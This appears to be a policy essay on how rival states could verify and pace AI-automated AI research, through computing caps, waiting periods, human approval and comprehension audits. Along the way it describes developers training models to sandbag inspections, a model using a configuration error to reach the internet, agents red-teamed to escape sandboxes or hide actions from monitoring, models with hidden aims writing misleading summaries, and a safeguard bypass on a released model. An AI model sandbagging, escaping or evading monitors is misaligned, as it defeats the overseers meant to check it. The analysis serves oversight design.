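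A cap of this kind limits what makes inspectors' findings go out of date. But a developer whose finished model exceeded the cap would have to leave it unused until the next period, which would give the developer a strong reason to make the model do badly on the tests.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect whether a developer had trained a model to underperform at AI research. The auditors would fine-tune the model on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden skill, and have AI systems review the developer's research for signs of such training. This is plausible for an American auditor inside an American company, but a rival state would be reluctant to grant the access to weights and research records that these checks require.

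### Making new models wait

Under another AI Futures Project proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to build others.

The length of the wait could matter a great deal. In Burtsev's example, the effect of an improvement could grow more than a hundredfold in a year if each development cycle took two weeks, but would grow by less than a third if each took nine months.

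A developer could still finish a new model every month, as long as it used only older models to build each one. The main benefit for inspectors is time, since a 60-day inspection would end about seven months before the model could work on its successors. The AI Futures Project also expects that companies would usually release a model to the public before using it for research.

The project's forecasts show faster progress than the computing shares do at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher levels, where inspectors would probably need the extra time most. People who doubt that automated research will accelerate also have less reason to object to the rule, because it would slow little if they are right.

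Inspectors could check compliance with the rule by listing the hashes of all models old enough to use and confirming that research chips run only those models. They would need to allow exceptions for testing new models, and they would have to stop developers from doing research on the chips that serve customers. A developer might also claim that an old model it had post-trained last week was still the same model, so the parties would have to restart the nine-month wait whenever an update counted as a new generation.

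### Deriving a limit from inspection capacity

Two teams that each take 60 days to inspect a model can keep up with one new model every 30 days. The agreement should set 30 days as the minimum gap between models, because a quota of twelve a year would let a developer finish all twelve in December. If three companies shared the two teams, each could finish a model every 90 days.

A requirement to inspect can mean little if developers don't have to wait for the inspection to finish. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry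 out the evaluations.

A minimum gap between models would not be enough alone, because developers could save up improvements for the next one. Suppose research ran at ten times today's pace and AI software doubled in quality about every two weeks. With one model every 30 days, each would be more than four times better than the last. If governments then allowed only four models a year and research kept its pace, each would be about a hundred times better.

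The parties therefore also need to limit improvement. They could begin by deciding how much better the newest model may be before a finding about an older one stops being useful. If they chose 50%, software could improve by at most 50% during an inspection of I days, so it could double no faster than once every:

I × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 1.7 × I days

The table applies this to the three inspection times estimated earlier for human inspectors, AI inspectors, and AI inspectors with a five-day limit on objections. It uses Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months as today's pace.

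| Inspection time | Minimum gap between models with two teams | Fastest doubling allowed | Compared with today's pace |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 days | 30 days | 103 days | 1.3 times |
| 36 days | 18 days | 62 days | 2.2 times |
| 14 days | 7 days | 24 days | 5.7 times |

Even with the slowest inspectors in the table, the limit could allow somewhat faster progress than today's. Developers would also have a reason to help inspectors work faster, because faster inspections would raise the developers' speed limit. But the 50% figure is a political choice, and nobody can measure the quality of AI software very precisely, so the parties would need to leave a wide margin.

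*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes basing the limit instead on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. For a treaty, this would have to be longer than the time needed to inspect a model and respond to a violation. If inspection took 60 days and governments needed 90 days to respond, the limit would have to keep every developer more than 150 days away from gravely dangerous capabilities. Estimating that distance would be difficult, especially if automated research kept shortening it.

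### Slowing down only when the danger rises

IFP does not recommend slowing research yet. It wants CAISI to work out in advance which automated research activities could cause severe harm, and at what threshold. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to serving customers, developing applications, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. IFP says progress under this plan could still be much faster than today's. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses could raise the threshold for slowing down.

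A rival state couldn't easily tell whether such encouragement was working. It could more easily check where the computing power went, so an international version of IFP's plan would probably need a computing cap that took effect at the threshold.

In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors inside each company would estimate the chance that its work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. As an example, the project suggests an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the total risk over 17 months would be about 40%, the level the project thinks the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The project calls this threshold enormously high.

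Unlike a cap on computing, a limit on risk would reward companies for using slower but safer methods. But it would work poorly between rival states because nobody can measure the risk of an AI takeover directly, so each government could appoint assessors who found its own companies safe. The project acknowledges that even within one country, a government could abuse such a system to punish a company it disliked.

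Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", relies more on the companies. They would admit embedded evaluators and then coordinate on a slower pace of progress, after which governments would cooperate globally. Chinese readers may suspect a commercial motive. Amodei's company, Anthropic, had already called for a slowdown in June, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that it had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Such suspicion would give China another reason to demand proof that American companies have slowed down, though a commercial motive wouldn't make the proposal wrong.

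### Banning the research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would halt progress towards superintelligence instead of slowing it. It would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. A more efficient training algorithm could do both, because it would let a secret project train a better model with fewer chips.

A limit on computing power alone would not last. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt has to cover computing power, algorithms and data, so that progress in one doesn't undo the limits on another.

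Inspectors would enforce the research ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. These methods can reveal what people are working on, but they would become less useful as AI systems took over the research. The parties would therefore have to ban or closely monitor automated research before it reached that stage.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has shown that an AI company can stop some research while other work continues. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped using its most advanced models for certain tasks in its research clusters, including some that involved executing code. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*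 (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while smaller-scale training continued.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

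Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It has since delayed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January.

The disruption these pauses caused suggests that the companies took them seriously. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused great cost and delay to its frontier research. But the companies decided what to stop and when to restart, and the two OpenAI pauses of known length lasted two weeks or less. A treaty might require a pause of months while a rival kept working.

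No rival government verified any of the pauses. Public release dates would have misled a rival trying to check, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol during its 11-day pause. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but even these two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

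### Objections to pacing

Critics can object that a limit nobody can verify binds only honest states. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could slow down temporarily without an agreement. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models and algorithms to copy. In 2025, Scher and colleagues put the catch-up time at only about six months. Either estimate might justify a short American slowdown, but neither would support a lasting agreement between rivals.

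A state might also gain little by cheating. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum summary of the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040, claims that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the permitted ones. That depends on how strict the limit is. A state that hid 1,000 chips would have 1% as many as a developer using 100,000 for research, but 20% as many as one limited to 5,000. A strict limit therefore needs more accurate verification than a loose one.

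Slower research would also delay benefits such as new medicines and faster economic growth. IFP wants to redirect resources instead of leaving them idle partly because it takes this delay seriously. Under the AI Futures Project's division of computing power, customers would still get at least 70%, so people could keep finding uses for existing models while they waited longer for benefits that depend on more capable ones. How much the delay matters depends on how dangerous fast research would be, and researchers disagree widely about that.

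Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One argued, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but may have little to do with whether research is about to run out of control. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes that danger more directly but is hard to measure. Another interviewee called verification "a nightmare". Others feared that governments would set limits too early and block useful work, or too late to help.

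Many of the sceptics preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring, which governments could adapt as they learned more. Reporting would help inspectors see an acceleration coming, but it would not give them more time to examine each model. A crude limit also has an advantage for rivals, because two governments that distrust each other can more easily agree on whether a chip was running than on whether a model was dangerous. One former employee of a leading AI company recognised this advantage, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The governments could reduce the drift by reviewing the limit at fixed dates, as long as the old limit stayed in force when they couldn't agree on a new one.

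The hardest objection to answer today seems to be that states lack the tools to verify a moderate limit. IFP warns that, without better verification technology, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than that it uses only 5% of its computing power for research. The AI Futures Project accepts that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily.

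A further danger of a long shutdown is that both states would have large numbers of unused chips ready for research, so progress could suddenly become very fast if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040 includes a way for each side to destroy the other's computing capacity if that happened, but rivals would find this hard to accept.

States could avoid some of this by preparing earlier. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies start by devoting 5–20% of their computing power to published safety research, while engineers develop equipment that restricts existing data centres to running finished models. With that equipment, a state could stop training at a site without cutting off the site's customers.

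## Requiring human approval of each new model

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western experts agreed in Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They met as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the same rule to systems that create others "of similar or greater abilities", so it would cover a model that builds its own successor.

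The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 Beijing signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of computer science's Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The organisers' *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Senior Chinese officials responded with enthusiasm, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), but the signatories could not commit any government.

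They also didn't specify which humans must approve a new system, when they must do so, or how much they must know about it. "Assistance" could mean designing the experiments, or only pressing a button to start a training run that AI systems had planned. On the weakest reading, fully automated research would comply as long as somebody pressed the button for each model.

### Who approves

| Approver | What it mainly protects against | Who gains a veto |
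|---|---|---|
| The developer | AI systems building a successor that no person chose to build | The company's managers |
| The developer's government | A company taking risks that its own country would not accept | That government |
| The rival state | A model that threatens the rival | The rival, over its competitor's research |
| Both states together | Risks that either government recognises | Each government, over both countries' models |

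Approval by the developer is the easiest kind to adopt, and OpenAI already requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use. But the people who approve the model work for the company that wants to use it.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice in September 2024, points towards government approval, since developers would have to show their domestic authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross the red lines. A government could stop a reckless company this way, but its approval would do little to reassure a rival state, which would learn only that the government had approved a model from its own country, perhaps because it wanted the model for its armed forces.

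If the rival has to approve each new model, it gets the assurance it wants but can also hold back a competitor. A state that was behind could refuse every new model until it caught up. The parties could limit refusals to agreed grounds, such as a failed test, but they would still argue about whether a model had failed.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to joint approval, since American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any medium-sized training run. The two countries would also be the first members of the agreement's governing council, which would start small so that it could change the rules more quickly.

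Requiring both governments to approve each model stops more dangerous models than requiring only one approval, but it also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose each government's reviewers stop 60% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of harmless ones. If the two groups of reviewers err independently, together they stop 84% of dangerous models and refuse 19% of harmless ones. If both groups rely on the same misleading report, the second review adds almost no protection.

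### When to ask for approval

Requiring approval before a model is trained can stop a dangerous project before the developer has spent months on it. But the approvers can judge only a plan, and automated researchers may change that plan during the training run.

If approval comes before internal use, the approvers can test a finished model before it influences its successors. They would still miss harm during training, when a model may already be attempting tasks on real computers. The developer will also have paid for the model by then, so refusal is more expensive.

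Approval before release is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can see when a model goes on sale. But it is the weakest of the three approval points for automated research, since a developer could use a model to build several successors without ever selling it. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

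Human approval is probably most useful just before a model's first substantial use in research, with a simpler approval of the plan before the largest training runs. If a developer had a new model ready every 10 days, it would need about 36 research approvals a year.

### When a signature loses its meaning

A person approving a model every 10 days would have to rely on a summary of what thousands of AI agents had done since the last approval. The most practical way to get one would be to ask an AI system, perhaps the one that had done the work. If that system had made a mistake without noticing it, or had a hidden aim, the summary might leave out what the approver most needed to know.

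Some staff at AI companies already describe this kind of dependence. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Under Anthropic's definition, work can count as "led" by Claude even if the person who approves the results doesn't understand them.

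Studies of code review provide broader evidence than these individual accounts. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can approve or reject before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

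| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Because there were more reviewers, total careful review grew by roughly 50–70%, but the number of pull requests tripled.

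The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues warn that many defects do not lead to reversals. Programmers usually reverse a change because it causes a visible problem, and a hidden aim in a model might not cause one for a long time.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

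Often no person reviews an agent's code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined a sample of 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. People visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true if people review a smaller share of AI-generated code but examine that share more closely.

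### Less comment on more code in AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues used 2,135 public code repositories to compare activity in open-source AI projects in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with activity from October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

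The two measurements cover different groups, but together they suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. As at the software company, the amount of code grew much faster than the amount of careful review.

Other measures in the paper give less reason for concern. People still reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without traceable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to repositories with more contributors.

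It is also hard to tell how much of the decline in comments was due to AI. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, and many of the others probably contained AI-written code too. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to add. A leading AI company's secret work may also differ from public projects.

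### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check that somebody at the developer still understands the research. Independent auditors who are experts in the field first learn how the developer works. They then follow its projects and choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, either at random or because it is important or people seem to have paid it little attention.

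The auditors study the code, results and records before notifying the staff responsible. They then call them to a meeting at short notice, so that the staff cannot spend weeks learning what they should already know. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution is on hold until it does.

The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last 90 minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or write answers. They pass as a group, so one person can explain the data and another the software. The proposal sets three tiers of understanding:

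| Required understanding | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The auditors can pass the team, pass it on condition that it fills a gap by a deadline, or fail it. After a failure, the developer must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its authority to release systems and have to withdraw earlier ones. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

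In a fictional example from the paper, a team has built software that automatically promotes the best version of a model for other teams to test. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes training runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in those runs' missing scores with the median from completed runs. The software could therefore promote a version from an unfinished run based on results the run never produced, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every pull request.

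No AI company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot in which two full-time auditors would do at least 22 audits. This would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. If one contribution in ten would fail, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

At about two audits a week, the auditors could examine only three contributions per model if a new model appeared every 10 days. Their chance of finding a failure before any given approval would be about 27%. With this many auditors, the method is better suited to judging over several months whether a developer's staff still understand their research than to supporting each approval.

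### Slowing research to the speed of understanding

Research under this rule could go no faster than people could learn what their AI systems had done. If agents finished a contribution in a day but their human team needed a week to understand it, the team could accept 52 contributions a year instead of 365. Adding researchers would raise the limit, which would favour the state with more trained people.

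Supporters consider this slowdown the purpose of the rule. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, and argue that AI reviewers cannot replace human understanding until somebody shows that the replacement is safe. Critics would object that the slowdown delays useful discoveries and gives an advantage to a rival that ignores the rule. Some researchers and companies, including the start-up Recursive, want to automate AI research fully. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Recursive acknowledges that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

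Developers could have AI systems explain their work to staff before an audit, so that the staff learn it faster. This seems reasonable if the staff can then answer questions unaided. But they could sincerely repeat an explanation that left out a fault, so the auditors would have to compare their answers with the code and the results.

### Audits between rivals

People who understand their work perfectly may still build a dangerous model. The audits don't require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, so a team could explain every step of its training method and pass, even if the model had an aim that nobody noticed.

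The audits would be even weaker against a state that was cheating. Engineers who had given a model a secret loyalty would understand that work well, and they could answer every other question truthfully. Bodkin and colleagues also accept that an audit could miss secret research. They expect a company's controls on computing power to make large secret projects difficult, but a government could order the company to bypass those controls.

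Both governments have reason to fear that their own developers will lose track of what automated research is doing, and comprehension audits are more useful against that danger. Each government could adopt the audits for its own protection, even if the other did not.

A state would find it hard to accept a rival's auditors, because they would need roughly the training that a developer gives new technical staff and would go home knowing how the developer builds its models. Using AI inspectors whose memory operators can erase would not solve this, because the proposal requires the human auditors to understand the work themselves. The examinations also depend on staff being able to admit ignorance without punishment. If a failed examination could stop a national project, the government would have a strong reason to coach the staff.

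The states could instead let auditors from a third country do the examinations, with each state choosing at random which of the other's contributions the auditors examine. The rival would receive only the grade and confirmation that the developer had stopped using the system if required to. It would have to trust the auditors, but it could send its own inspectors to check that the developer had stopped.

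## What happens when a model is ready before its inspection is finished

Inspections, human approvals and comprehension audits all take time, so a developer will often have a new model ready before inspectors finish examining it. The agreement therefore needs a default rule on whether the developer may use the model in the meantime.

### Four default rules

Suppose inspectors have reached day 30 of the 60-day inspection estimated earlier. They have confirmed that they have the right model and are three days from finishing their tests, which have found nothing alarming so far. They will then spend the remaining 27 days writing up the finding and getting both governments to accept it. The developer wants the model to start work on its successor today.

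| Default rule | What the developer may do on day 30 | Who gains if the inspection drags on |
|---|---|---|
| No use until clearance | Nothing except help the inspectors | The inspecting state |
| Use allowed after 30 days without an objection | Start using the model fully | The developer |
| Use that widens as the inspection proceeds | Use the model on a few research chips, with people checking its work | The inspecting state, but less than under a complete ban |
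| Use allowed at once, with a duty to withdraw the model if it fails | Continue the research it began a month ago | The developer |

Of these rules, only a ban on use until clearance guarantees a finding before the model has influenced its successors. It delays the developer by at least another 30 days, and longer if the governments can't agree.

With a 30-day deadline, the developer can go ahead with a model just before inspectors finish testing it. Inspectors could object on day 30 simply to gain time, but if any objection were enough, they could delay every model past the deadline. The agreement should accept only objections that name a failed test or a missing record. It should also let inspectors halt a model if they find a serious problem after the deadline.

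Under staged use, the developer could first run the model on computers cut off from the internet. Once the model had passed tests of its hacking ability, it could do supervised research on perhaps 5% of the developer's research chips. It could not write training data for other models until both governments had accepted the inspectors' finding. The developer would lose less by waiting, but some of the benefits of early use are permanent. If the model invented a more efficient training method in its first week, the developer would still know the method after the model failed its inspection.

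A duty to withdraw is easy to carry out for a single model. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Withdrawing a failed model's descendants is harder. If a new model appeared every 10 days, the developer could have six newer ones by day 60, all partly trained on the failed model's work. The duty would have to cover every model the failed one had helped to make, and inspectors would need records identifying them. The developer could lose two months of research, so its government would have a strong reason to dispute the inspectors' finding.

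### Stalling and obstruction

When a developer can't use a model before clearance, a rival can slow the developer's research without claiming that anything is wrong. The rival's inspectors can ask for more records, repeat a test, or wait for a colleague's visa. If they stretched each inspection from 60 days to 90, a developer whose models were inspected one at a time could start using a better model in its research four times a year instead of six.

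If a developer may use a model whenever inspectors haven't objected by the deadline, the developer has a reason to stall. It might spend 20 of the 30 days allowed for inspection arguing about which computers the inspectors may use, leaving them 10 days for tests that take 28.

Each state inspects the other, so fear of retaliation would somewhat discourage both from stalling inspections. But a state with one model awaiting inspection has much less to lose from mutual stalling than a state with five.

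The simplest remedy for obstruction is to pause the inspection period while the developer refuses access. American merger law works in much the same way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the companies generally must wait until 30 days after supplying them, so a company that withholds documents delays its own merger. If the waiting period ends and the government hasn't gone to court, the companies may merge. In the AI example, 20 days of refused access would move the deadline from day 30 to day 50.

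Inspectors could abuse this rule by demanding something the developer can't provide and then claiming it refused access. The agreement should therefore list the records, computers and staff that inspectors may ask for, and both sides should log the time of every request and reply.

The two states could agree on a panel of three experts to settle disputes about whether a request was on the list. Each state could name one expert, and those two could choose the third. Rivals would probably accept the panel more easily if it ruled within a few days and only on access, not on whether a model was dangerous. The states would also have to agree on what happens if the panel fails to decide.

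The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem well. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the treaty organisation's governing body, the Executive Council, vote against it within 12 hours, so the accused state can't prevent an inspection by keeping the council undecided. The state must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Inspectors then have 84 hours to work, unless both sides agree to extend the inspection.

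While the two sides argue over access, the inspected state has to record the vehicles leaving the site. An agreement on AI could similarly require a developer to preserve its logs and keep the model switched off during a dispute. Nobody knows how well the convention's limits would work in practice, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in its first twenty-five years. The convention's 84-hour limit on inspections would also be too short for most of the tests an AI model needs.

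Penalties for bad-faith delay are difficult to apply because a government can nearly always give an innocent reason for being slow. Penalising any delay, whatever the reason, would be easier. Each day of refused access could add two days to the inspection deadline, and each day inspectors overran could be deducted from their next inspection. This might discourage habitual stalling, but a state that badly wanted to stop one particular model would accept the penalty.

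### How drug regulators combine the rules

The FDA uses different defaults at different stages. A company that wants to test a new drug on people submits its plan and may usually begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. But the company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The agency aims to decide on a standard application in about ten months, and if it misses that target, the company has to keep waiting.

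This division makes sense for AI models too. A small, supervised trial could go ahead if inspectors have not responded, but any use that shapes the next model would need their explicit approval.

The FDA also approves some drugs for serious conditions on early evidence, provided it can withdraw them if later trials fail. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. Results from a larger trial showed in 2019 that the drug didn't work, but its maker fought the withdrawal and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. An AI developer could build many generations of models in four years, so a duty to withdraw a model would have to take effect before any appeal.

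### How long waiting is worthwhile

A delay is worthwhile while the expected harm it avoids exceeds its cost. Suppose that waiting for inspectors lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, because they would catch half of the dangerous models. If a disaster would cost 1,000 units, the wait avoids an expected loss of:

(0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 10 units

If an inspection saves 10 units and each day without the model means a loss of 0.2 units, the longest worthwhile wait is 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 days. A 60-day inspection would lose 12 units, 2 more than it saved.

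The parties could do better by asking which days of the inspection reduce the risk. Suppose nine-tenths of the reduction comes from access and testing, which take 33 days. Waiting until then avoids 9 units of harm but loses 6.6 through delay. Waiting another 27 days for writing and negotiation avoids only 1 more unit and loses another 5.4. On these numbers, the developer should be able to start using a model as soon as inspectors finish their tests, if they have found nothing serious.

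Past losses shouldn't affect the decision whether to continue an inspection. On day 30, the developer has lost 6 units and can't get them back. It would lose 6 more by waiting another 30 days, so waiting would make sense only if the remaining work lowered the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points.

The two states would insert different numbers, as in this illustration:

| | Loss from a disaster | Fall in risk from waiting | Cost per day | Longest worthwhile wait |
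|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 1,000 | 1 point | 0.2 | 50 days |
| Developer's government | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 10 days |
| Rival government | 1,500 | 2 points | 0.05 | 600 days |

The developer's government trusts its own company's tests, so it expects less benefit from the inspection than the rival does. It also loses tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage while the model is unused. The rival counts as a risk the possibility that the model will help its opponent in a war, which the developer's government may see as a benefit. The rival also loses little by waiting, and if the delay helps it catch up, it benefits however long the inspection takes.

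Faster research would widen the disagreement, because one government could emphasise the progress lost by waiting and the other the added danger from each model. If each day brought ten times as much progress, the loss from waiting could rise from 0.2 to 2 units a day, and the longest worthwhile wait would fall from 50 days to five. But if the risk from each model also rose tenfold, so that waiting lowered it from 20% to 10%, the longest worthwhile wait would be 50 days again.

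Nobody can measure any of these quantities well enough to repeat the calculation for each model. The states would do better to do it once, when they negotiate a general deadline. Neither state then knows exactly whose models will be waiting later, although one that expects to lead will still push for a shorter deadline.

### The American cases of 2026

American AI developers don't need government approval to release a model. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release the models it will help create.

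President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary early access programme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests.

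Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, enough for a 60-day inspection. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

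The programme gives evaluators time, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government can't use it to approve or block a launch. The order also rules out using the programme to create mandatory licensing. If officials found a serious problem on day 29, they could only try to persuade the company to wait.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had already released. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company launched both on 9 June, and the government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model.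 Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier works in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

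This resembled a rule that allows use but requires withdrawal after a failure. The suspension took effect quickly because customers used the models through online services, whereas nobody could have recalled published weights. It is less clear whether the suspension prevented much harm. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the country endured 19 days of disruption for a very small reduction in risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says CAISI's researchers also judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

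The case also suggests that states should agree beforehand on what justifies a suspension and what would end it. Anthropic says the industry has no accepted way to rate how serious a bypass is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It proposes scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Rival states would still disagree about the scores, but they would be using the same criteria.

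OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closer to staged use. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release and divide access into restricted tiers after officials judged that the model had abilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

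### Why rules about release miss internal use

These measures mostly concern people outside the company that built the model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further than the 30-day programme by requiring government testing, but only before a model reaches the market. The developer could meanwhile use the model to build its successor.

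In the earlier example, an inspection takes 60 days and a new model appears every 10. If the agreement forbids only public release, the developer can use a new model for research from the first day. By the time inspectors clear it for customers, the developer may have six newer models and no longer want to sell the old one. The rule would have delayed the developer's revenue without slowing its research. It might even speed up the research, because chips set aside for the new model's customers would be free during the inspection.

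IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between a company's internal models and those available to everyone else, giving the company considerable economic power or an advantage in cyberattacks. A rival government would worry about the same gap, since the developer's armed forces could also have access to the internal models.

Sobhan reports that the export controls on Anthropic covered its foreign employees, so they did apply inside the company. But they restricted people by nationality rather than by what they did with the model, so American employees could apparently have used it to work on a successor without breaching the controls.

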